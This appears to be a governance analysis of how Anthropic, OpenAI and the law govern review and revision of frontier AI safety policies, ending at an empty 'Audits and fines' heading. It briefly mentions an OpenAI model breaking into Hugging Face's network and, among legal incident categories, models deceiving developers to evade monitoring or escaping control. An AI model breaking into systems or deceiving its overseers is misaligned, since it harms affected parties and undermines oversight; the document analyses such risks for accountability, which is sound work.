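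The case is weaker evidence that incidents cause revisions. OpenAI's models were already approaching or crossing thresholds in the old framework, so the company might have started the rewrite without the break-in. If its policy had named both kinds of event as triggers, OpenAI would have had to begin a review when the first one occurred, and outsiders could have checked whether it did.

### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

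On 19 November 2026, a Swedish news site relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before its stock-market debut. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) is an AI-written summary based on the newspaper's headline and opening lines, so it is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic's share-sale filings, which Zinner quotes, support the main claim.

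In the original filing, of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it declared the threshold met and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

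At this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and improve its search for jailbreaks. It also plans to publish its findings in risk reports, subject to outside review. The word "activated" doesn't quite fit these measures, because some of the work had begun months earlier and the policy sets no deadline, counted from the determination, for completing any of it.

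The 30-day deadline for an extra analysis doesn't clearly help either. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a particular internal model could pose much greater risks than those it has already analysed. The determination it made on 10 November was about its expected rate of progress and didn't name a model. Its previous risk report came out in August, so the next could come as late as February 2027 and still be on time.

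Five days before the determination, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including whether it was meeting its policy and what new safety steps it was taking (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

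The pause was a larger step than anything in the company's own plan for this threshold. The policy requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in some circumstances that depend on competitors, for example if it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model past the threshold and it can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. Otherwise, pausing is optional. The announcement came 20 days after the determination, but the timing doesn't prove that the determination led to the announcement.

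It is hard to judge whether Anthropic declared the threshold met in time. METR raised the possibility that the company had already crossed it by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved doubted this. If it had, the determination came at least 118 days late, or nearly one doubling if the doubling time is four months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought by November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. This was her own reading of the report and the policy.

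Letting the company act on what it expects sensibly avoided waiting for old data, but it also made the trigger harder to check. At Anthropic's request, METR left out most of the evidence it had found most informative about risk, including forecasts for future models. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, outsiders could see only that Anthropic had declared the threshold met and could not test whether it should have done so sooner. For a trigger based on forecasts, the company could at least give an independent reviewer the forecast and its date in advance, and publish both once they are less sensitive.

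### A worked schedule

Suppose a developer expects task length to double about every four months, accepts slightly less than threefold growth between full reviews, and wants a quicker check halfway through. Those choices lead to the schedule below. The deadlines after a trigger are a matter of judgement. Thirty days matches the time Anthropic allows itself for an extra analysis, and 90 days gives the developer time to draft and approve new text.

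| When | What the company does | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | Checks each threshold against the latest tests and looks for triggers it missed | A short note, even if it changes nothing |
| Every 6 months | Reviews all thresholds and safeguards, using a new risk report | A decision to keep or revise each part, with reasons |
| Every 12 months | Has an outsider check compliance, and recalculates the interval | The outsider's findings and the new interval |
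| Within 3 days of a trigger | Names the person in charge and decides on emergency measures | Notice of the trigger, unless this would add to the danger |
| Within 30 days of a trigger | Reviews the parts of the policy that the event affects | A decision, and any temporary rules for releases |
| Within 90 days of a trigger | Finishes any revision that the review called for | The new text, or an explanation of the delay |

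Say the company holds full reviews on 1 March and 1 September, with shorter checks on 1 June and 1 December. On 10 April it learns that one of its models has broken into a customer's network. Without a trigger, it could wait 52 days until the June check, or 144 days until the next full review, by which time the length of tasks that models can complete would have more than doubled. Under the schedule, it must decide on emergency measures by 13 April, finish its review by 10 May and publish any new text by 9 July.

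The September review still goes ahead, because an incident review covers only what the incident exposed. If a company restarted the calendar after each incident, a run of cyber incidents could keep it from reviewing its biological thresholds for a year.

The review interval should change with the pace of progress. If the company's tests imply a doubling time of two months instead of four, a six-month interval would allow eightfold growth, so the company should hold full reviews every three months. If the doubling time lengthens to seven months, the company could wait about ten months for the same growth that six months allowed at the four-month rate. It might still prefer six months, since a few unnecessary meetings do less harm than a missed threshold.

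This schedule could still fail if staff simply copy each quarterly note from the previous one. The company can make this harder by stating in each note which test result would have led it to reopen a threshold, and how close the latest tests came. Readers can then see whether the margin is shrinking.

The company may also fail to notice a trigger, as Anthropic admitted it had with past accelerations. Its own reports may be too reassuring. METR found that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. It helps if someone outside the management chain can declare a trigger. The embedded evaluators Amodei describes, who have access similar to employees', might be well placed to do this, but only if the policy lets them.

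Too many triggers would leave the policy team little time for dangers that develop slowly. If every jailbreak starts a 30-day review, for example, the team will always be working on the latest event. Grouping related events into one review would help, as long as the deadline is still counted from the earliest event.

As a model approaches a threshold, the company will face pressure to redefine the trigger. The new definition is sometimes better, but the company should still report its results under both definitions for one full cycle, so that it can't avoid a review by changing the wording shortly before one is due.

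A company that sets its own review schedule can also change it. The thezvi blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because the company can change it at any time. The same objection would apply to this schedule. A modest protection is to let a longer interval take effect only after the company has completed the next review due under the old schedule.

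## Approving and publishing changes, and telling a correction from a weakening

If a company has to finish its next scheduled review before it can move to a longer interval, it can't revise its policy to escape a review that is almost due. To protect its other promises in a similar way, it has to settle in advance who approves a change, how much warning people get, what it publishes, and which version of the policy applies to a model its staff are already testing.

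### Who approves a change

Anthropic and OpenAI have different people approve changes to their safety policies, and neither has a rule for models already under assessment when the policy changes. The table compares version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework.

| Step | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified |
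| Advice | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group |
| Approval | Board of directors | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Notice before the change takes effect | None required | None required |
| Published record | New text and a changelog | Not specified, though version 2 includes a list of key changes |
| Models already under assessment | No rule | No rule |

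Anthropic's board can withhold its approval if it has doubts, whereas the decision of OpenAI's chief executive stands unless the board overturns it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive or a designate appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which the framework says has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but it doesn't promise to publish the result.

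In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish new text before any change took effect. Version 3.0 allows it to publish on the same day the change takes effect, and Anthropic announced that version on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect.

Anthropic's changelog has also become less informative for large revisions. It explained eleven changes under separate headings for version 2.0, but has only two sentences for version 3.0, one of which refers readers to a blog post. The post explains the main ideas but not every change. For example, the new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and GovAI, a research group on AI governance, found no explanation for this in the text.

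A company can also change what a rule means without changing its wording. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decided how to read unintentionally ambiguous passages, and the company aimed to clarify them in the next update. Someone has to make these decisions, but the company should record each one with its date. Otherwise a series of lenient readings could weaken the policy without appearing in any changelog.

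A sound procedure would have six steps:

1. The proposer sets out the old and new wording side by side and marks each change as adding a duty, removing one or clarifying one.
2. Someone with no part in launching models checks those labels. If the two disagree, the company treats the change as removing a duty.
3. The board votes on each change separately, so that it can accept a good correction without also accepting a weakening.
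4. Before the changes take effect, the company publishes the new text, a marked-up comparison and the reason for each change.
5. The company records which version applies to each model under assessment.
6. Staff check any other document that relies on the policy. OpenAI's compliance framework, for instance, applies parts of the Preparedness Framework, so a change to one could leave the other out of date.

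### Four questions about a disputed change

A correction makes a rule serve its original purpose better, while a weakening lets the company do less about the same danger. A weakening is sometimes justified, such as when the company discovers that a safeguard doesn't work.

For each disputed change, it helps to ask what the policy required before, what it requires now, what reason the company gave, and how close the change was to a release it could affect. A company with a model ready to launch has the most to gain from a lighter rule. Staff are also likely to discover that a rule is badly written while preparing for a launch, so the timing doesn't prove bad faith. But the closer the release, the better the company's evidence for the change should be.

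### The insiders covered by Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Before May 2025, the only employees it explicitly did not aim to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees with no such access. After the change, the company therefore no longer had to guard against the people best placed to steal a model.

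Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that required the standard. The first is that novices use a model to make weapons. Anthropic argued that this threat depends on large numbers of people having an unguarded model, which is more likely through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they don't significantly affect the risk. The second is an AI system that sabotages the company from inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

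The second argument is convincing, but the first has a gap. Although the number of employees who could steal a model affects how likely a theft is, it doesn't limit how many people could use the model afterwards, because a thief could post the weights online. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak in a model it runs itself, but it can't recall weights that strangers have copied. Such a theft may still be very unlikely, or guarding against trusted engineers may cost too much, but the changelog doesn't estimate the likelihood or the cost.

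The timing makes this gap more important. Version 2.2 still described all of Anthropic's models as needing only the lower ASL-2 standard, and the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards later that month. Anthropic therefore narrowed the ASL-3 standard no more than 17 days before it first had to apply that standard. The changelog gives Anthropic's reason for thinking the wider standard unnecessary, but it cites no new evidence that would explain why the company dropped the requirement at that point.

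This was a weakening, though perhaps a justified one. Anthropic didn't say that it had been unable to meet the wider standard. Had it been unable to, it could have used interim measures, which its policy already allowed if they gave the same level of assurance and were quicker to put in place. If no such measures were available, outsiders would have learned more from a temporary exception with an end date than from a permanent change to the standard.

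### OpenAI's adjustment clause and marginal risk

Suppose a rival releases a model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons and has no safeguards. If OpenAI blocks such help in its own model, attackers can use the rival's, while biologists who use OpenAI's still run into refusals. Stricter safeguards at OpenAI might then prevent very little harm.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer has built or released a model at OpenAI's High or Critical danger level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

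OpenAI's list of changes describes this as a clarification of its "focus on marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what others already pose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by a critic of the company, describes the section as new. "New" is more accurate, because the section permits OpenAI to lower a safeguard, which goes beyond clarifying its duty to have one.

The other two leading examples of such rules come from Anthropic. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version considerably broadened the conditions for loosening them.

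| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead |
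| Minimum safeguards | Stronger than the rival's | None stated | At least the existing ASL-3 protections against weapons |
| What the company must disclose | The adjustment, with supporting information | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own | How it compares with competitors, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to encourage regulation |
| Approval | Chief executive or designate | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |

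OpenAI's clause sets the clearest limit, because the company's safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. But if the rival has none, almost any measure would meet that condition, and the limit would come mostly from the condition on overall risk.

That condition depends on how much risk counts as meaningful. Suppose five developers relax their safeguards, and each adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would add one percentage point. A company can avoid part of this problem by measuring its contribution against the risk before any developer relaxed its safeguards, and by publishing the running total.

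The framework also allows marginal risk to affect a decision in another way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgement, so the group could recommend a release partly because rivals' models were already dangerous, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. OpenAI could close this gap by applying the same conditions whenever a rival's model affects the decision.

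OpenAI timed its change better than Anthropic timed version 2.2, because OpenAI wrote the clause before it needed one. In April 2025 it wrote that its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, though it expected that to change soon.

The critic approves of the clause because a promise to stay safer than a rival and show the evidence is better than nothing, and because the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But the critic doesn't trust OpenAI to keep the promise. OpenAI's trial framework promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, and the critic says the company ignored that commitment. The 2025 text provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI considers it warranted, which the critic calls "weaker but more honest".

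That example shows the limits of comparing texts. Dropping a promise that the company never kept may not change its conduct, but it removes the standard outsiders could use to criticise that conduct. The record should therefore state whether the company had been meeting the old duty.

### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy opened with the company's promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

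Under the old commitment, if a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic had to pause training until that security was in place. If it couldn't adequately protect an existing model's weights, even with interim measures, it had to delete them. The commitment also required security against theft by states for its most dangerous threshold in automated AI research. Version 3.0 moved that level of security to the recommendations.

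But a footnote on page 13 of the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI conclude that all the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

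Version 3.0 describes three situations in which what competitors do affects what Anthropic must do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which in practice meant those past the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and deployment as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
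- **All the relevant competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety, it must at least match their overall reduction in risk. Again, it must delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match a significant improvement at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do so. It doesn't necessarily have to delay.

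These rules leave out the situation that most worries Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic, a careful rival and a careless rival are all about to build highly capable models at the same time. The first rule doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply if even one rival is careless. Anthropic could continue without delay, though it would have to try to match the careful rival's better safeguards if the cost was similar.

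Anthropic also has no duty to delay when it can't tell how careful its rivals are, because both duties require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors. The company admits that it will often lack enough information. Reversing the presumption would strengthen these commitments. For example, Anthropic could assume it was in the lead unless it had evidence that a competitor was close.

### Anthropic's reasons

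Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy was competition. It argued that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also found that the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models.

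The safeguards themselves were also difficult to achieve. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promises on paper by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

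Another reason, GovAI reports, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Lighter consequences make it easier for a company to declare honestly that it has reached a threshold.

These reasons justify different parts of the change. The impossibility of meeting RAND's highest level is a good reason not to promise it, but has little bearing on the level below, which Anthropic also moved to the recommendations. Ambiguous tests are a reason to change how the company judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not to require less once it has. Only the argument about competition supports making the safeguards depend on what rivals do.

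### GovAI's assessment and the critics' objections

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception in its footnote, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third option because using the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that the risk it added was small even when it wasn't. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

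Their main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny. A report that admits to high risk while defending a release would not have the same effect. In reply, they point out that they had never thought a pause likely and that Anthropic had always had a way out of the promise. This reduces the loss, but the possibility of a pause, however unlikely, could still have given more leverage to employees who wanted to delay a launch.

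GovAI describes a complaint from other critics, who felt that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund understand the complaint but largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, and they think the company can rebuild trust by following the new policy. The layout of version 2.2 supports the critics, because Anthropic put the promise in the first paragraph and the exception in a footnote near the end. A developer can easily avoid this by stating each exception next to the promise it limits.

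Another risk is that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports and roadmaps. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards works against this, but it binds only Anthropic. Version 3.0 makes safeguards depend on rivals, but OpenAI had added such a clause to its own policy ten months earlier, with the firmer requirement to stay ahead of the rival.

GovAI also thinks Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had already said that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". That explains why Anthropic might not rely on regulation, but not why it should put less effort into seeking it. The company did plan to publish proposals for rules that become stricter as risks grow.

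The most useful objection is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. Neither would cost much or depend on competitors. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, but version 3.0 contains no such figure. Anthropic's general reply is that it chose commitments that were difficult but achievable, and a staffing minimum seems to fit that description.

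Version 3.0 dropped the lower of the two automated-research thresholds in the same month that Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to show that Claude Opus 4.6 remained below it. Under version 2.2, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to make a full argument that it had reduced the risks from misaligned AI to acceptable levels. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promised that argument for models at that capability level, although risk reports could include parts of it. Version 3.0 did not, however, remove a safeguard that Anthropic was about to need for a weapons threshold.

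Version 3.0 therefore weakened Anthropic's future duties while improving what it discloses. It may still have been the right decision if the alternative was a promise the company expected to break. But more disclosure doesn't replace a duty to act, and calling the whole revision an improvement hides the weakened duties.

### Notice, independent approval and release decisions

A notice period would have made the most difference to version 2.2. If Anthropic had published it on 14 May with 30 days' notice, the narrower security standard would have applied from 13 June. Because the company activated ASL-3 in May, it would have had to meet the wider standard until 13 June or explain why it needed an exception.

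A 30-day notice period could have improved the text of version 3.0. GovAI had published its assessment by 17 March, 21 days after the policy took effect, so its suggestions could have reached Anthropic within such a period. Readers might also have caught the ambiguous definition of faster AI progress that Anthropic had to clarify in April.

When an old rule is causing harm, a notice period prolongs the harm. The company should be able to tighten a safeguard immediately, and an independent body could waive the notice period for an urgent correction. Most other changes can wait. If the old rule is only stricter than necessary, following it for another month will usually waste money or time but not reduce safety.

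Anthropic and OpenAI can both weaken their safety policies without independent approval. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before making changes. The board could therefore take away the Trust's power to approve risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, even if the Trust objected. Requiring the Trust to approve every weakening, including any change to its own powers, would prevent this. OpenAI could similarly require a vote by its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can currently review decisions but whose approval isn't needed.

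An independent body can still make mistakes, since it may lack technical staff or depend on the company for all its information. It should at least receive the marked-up text, the objections of the company's own experts and a list of the models affected. The company should also have to publish the body's reasons for approving a weakening, so that outsiders can judge whether the body properly reviewed the change.

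A ban on all policy changes during release decisions might never end, because developers now release models so often. It could also delay a useful tightening because of an unrelated model. A better rule would require each model to meet both the policy version in force when its formal assessment begins and any later version. Where they conflict, the stricter requirement would apply. The company could still revise its policy, but it couldn't use the revision to loosen the requirements for that model.

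This wouldn't work where the old version is incomplete. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no finished safeguards for a Critical model and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and addressed the safeguards for such models in the same announcement.

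A complete ban on changes would have stopped OpenAI from writing the missing standard, which it needed to do. But a company that writes a standard for a model it has already built can choose one that the model's existing safeguards meet. Such an addition therefore needs independent approval as much as a weakening does.

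## What the law requires on review and updating

California, New York and the European Union all let a frontier developer approve changes to its own safety policy. Their rules cover how often the company must review the policy, how soon it must disclose a change, and what happens if it breaks its own promises. Illinois will add a yearly outside audit from 2028.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) points out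 that the amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. Long passages of the two laws are now almost identical.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists 1 January 2027 as the start date for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection, and 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits.

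The fourth text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof that they comply with the Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
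| Who needs a framework | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Minimum review | Once per year | Once per year | Yearly update | Every 12 months |
| Earlier review | On any triggers the company chooses | On any triggers the company chooses | The yearly audit could prompt one | If the company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate |
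| Disclosing a material change | To the public within 30 days, with a justification | To the public within 30 days, with a justification | Framework must be public from 2028 | To the AI Office within five business days; public summary where necessary |
| Who hears about serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | State emergency agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, without undue delay |
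| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU fine is for breaking the AI Act, since the Code has no penalties of its own.

### Which companies need a framework

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used to fine-tune the model later. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must write a safety framework and keep it under review. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

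A start-up with revenue of $100 million could train a model as dangerous as the best from Anthropic or OpenAI and still not need a framework, so it would have nothing to review. California's legislators knew about this gap and wrote in the bill that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

The EU sets a threshold ten times lower and no minimum revenue. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to address this, for example by raising the threshold or giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk.

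### The yearly review

California and New York both require a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. A company that finds its framework adequate can therefore leave it unchanged, and it doesn't have to publish the result of the review.

"Once per year" is also imprecise. If it means once in each calendar year, a company could review its framework on 1 January 2027 and again on 31 December 2028, which is 730 days later. Requiring a review at least every 12 months seems closer to what the legislators wanted. OpenAI promises an assessment at least that often in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with these laws.

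Even 12 months is a long time between reviews given how fast models improve, but it is only the legal minimum. A developer that followed the half-yearly schedule set out earlier would easily meet it.

Both states require the framework to describe how the company revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates", but neither names an event that must start an early review. The word "any" suggests that a company may have no such criteria. Any trigger it does include becomes enforceable, because the company must comply with its own framework. A cautious company lawyer might well advise leaving triggers out, since a developer that promised to finish a review within 30 days of a serious incident could face a penalty for taking 60, while one that promised nothing could not.

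The Code is firmer, requiring a signatory under Measure 1.3 to assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is no longer following it. What counts as "reasonable grounds" is open to dispute, but a company can't avoid the duty by leaving review triggers out of its framework.

The Code also requires signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must include their assumptions and uncertainties, and can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. A company that expects to pass the next tier in March can then hold its review in January, before it has a finished model it wants to release.

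Between these assessments, signatories must keep a separate report on each model up to date. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception saves work on a model about to be superseded, but that model may stay on the market after the new one is released.

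### Thirty days to publish a change

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The RAISE Act has the same rule. SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) notes, so the company initially decides whether a change qualifies.

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to guard against sophisticated insiders. That changed what the company had to do, and a similar change to a framework required by law would surely be material, while correcting a typing error would not. A clarification is harder to classify, because the company may believe it is only stating what it always meant while an outsider reads it as a new and looser rule. Publishing every change with a reason would avoid this argument and take almost no extra work.

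The 30 days run after the change, so the law doesn't give anyone a chance to object before the company acts on it. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on timing because it requires publication by the day a new version takes effect. Neither state restricts what a company may change. A company can lower a safeguard or delete a threshold, as long as its framework still covers the subjects the law lists and it publishes its reasons.

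A company can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A prosecutor investigating a change made in 2027 could still seek the original wording in 2031.

### A change made on 1 March 2027

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $2 billion and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It operates in all three states and has signed the EU Code. On Monday 1 March 2027, it raises its threshold for biological weapons, so a model must give novices more help than before to count as dangerous. On 15 March, it releases a new model in the United States and Europe.

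| Date | What the developer must have done | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2027 | Given the AI Office the updated framework | EU Code |
| 15 March 2027 | Published a transparency report on the new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | California and New York |
| 15 March 2027 | Reported to the AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market | EU Code |
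| 31 March 2027 | Published the new framework and a justification | California and New York |
| 1 January 2028 | Begun to meet the duties on frameworks and audits | Illinois |
| 1 March 2028 | Finished its next review, if it reviewed the whole framework on 1 March 2027 and counts 12 months from then | California, New York and the EU Code |

The AI Office sees the new threshold a week before the release. People in California and New York may not see it until 16 days after the release, although the transparency report might give them some idea of how the company assessed the model.

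It is also unclear which threshold applies in the meantime. The states require a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. One could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, so it must assess the new model under the old threshold. The company could reply that the law expressly allows 30 days for publication, which implies that the new text may apply before it is published. The company can avoid the question by publishing on 1 March.

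Illinois's framework duties haven't begun, so they add nothing to the March deadlines. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners, addresses and contacts. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if any of this information materially changes, so a new weapons threshold doesn't trigger an early renewal.

### Incidents that the company must report

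Separate deadlines apply to reporting serious incidents. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours and requires reports to both the state emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In all three states, the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

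New York's 72-hour period starts either when the company determines that an incident has happened or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying the determination. Anthropic's own 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model has no such protection.

The definition of an incident is much narrower than the deadlines might suggest. California and New York cover four kinds:

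- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

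A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

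Under these definitions, OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in would be reportable only if it hurt someone, caused harm on a catastrophic scale, or involved the model deceiving OpenAI in the way the last item describes. A near miss can therefore fall outside the law. Lawmakers who want to learn from near misses would need a broader definition, perhaps with a shorter form for less serious events so that officials aren't overwhelmed.

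Companies must also send the states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months in both California and New York. A developer can set another reasonable schedule in California by informing the state in writing, but in New York the state office has to agree to it. A company doesn't have to review its framework when it files any of these reports, even if the facts reported would give it good reason to.

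### Audits and fines

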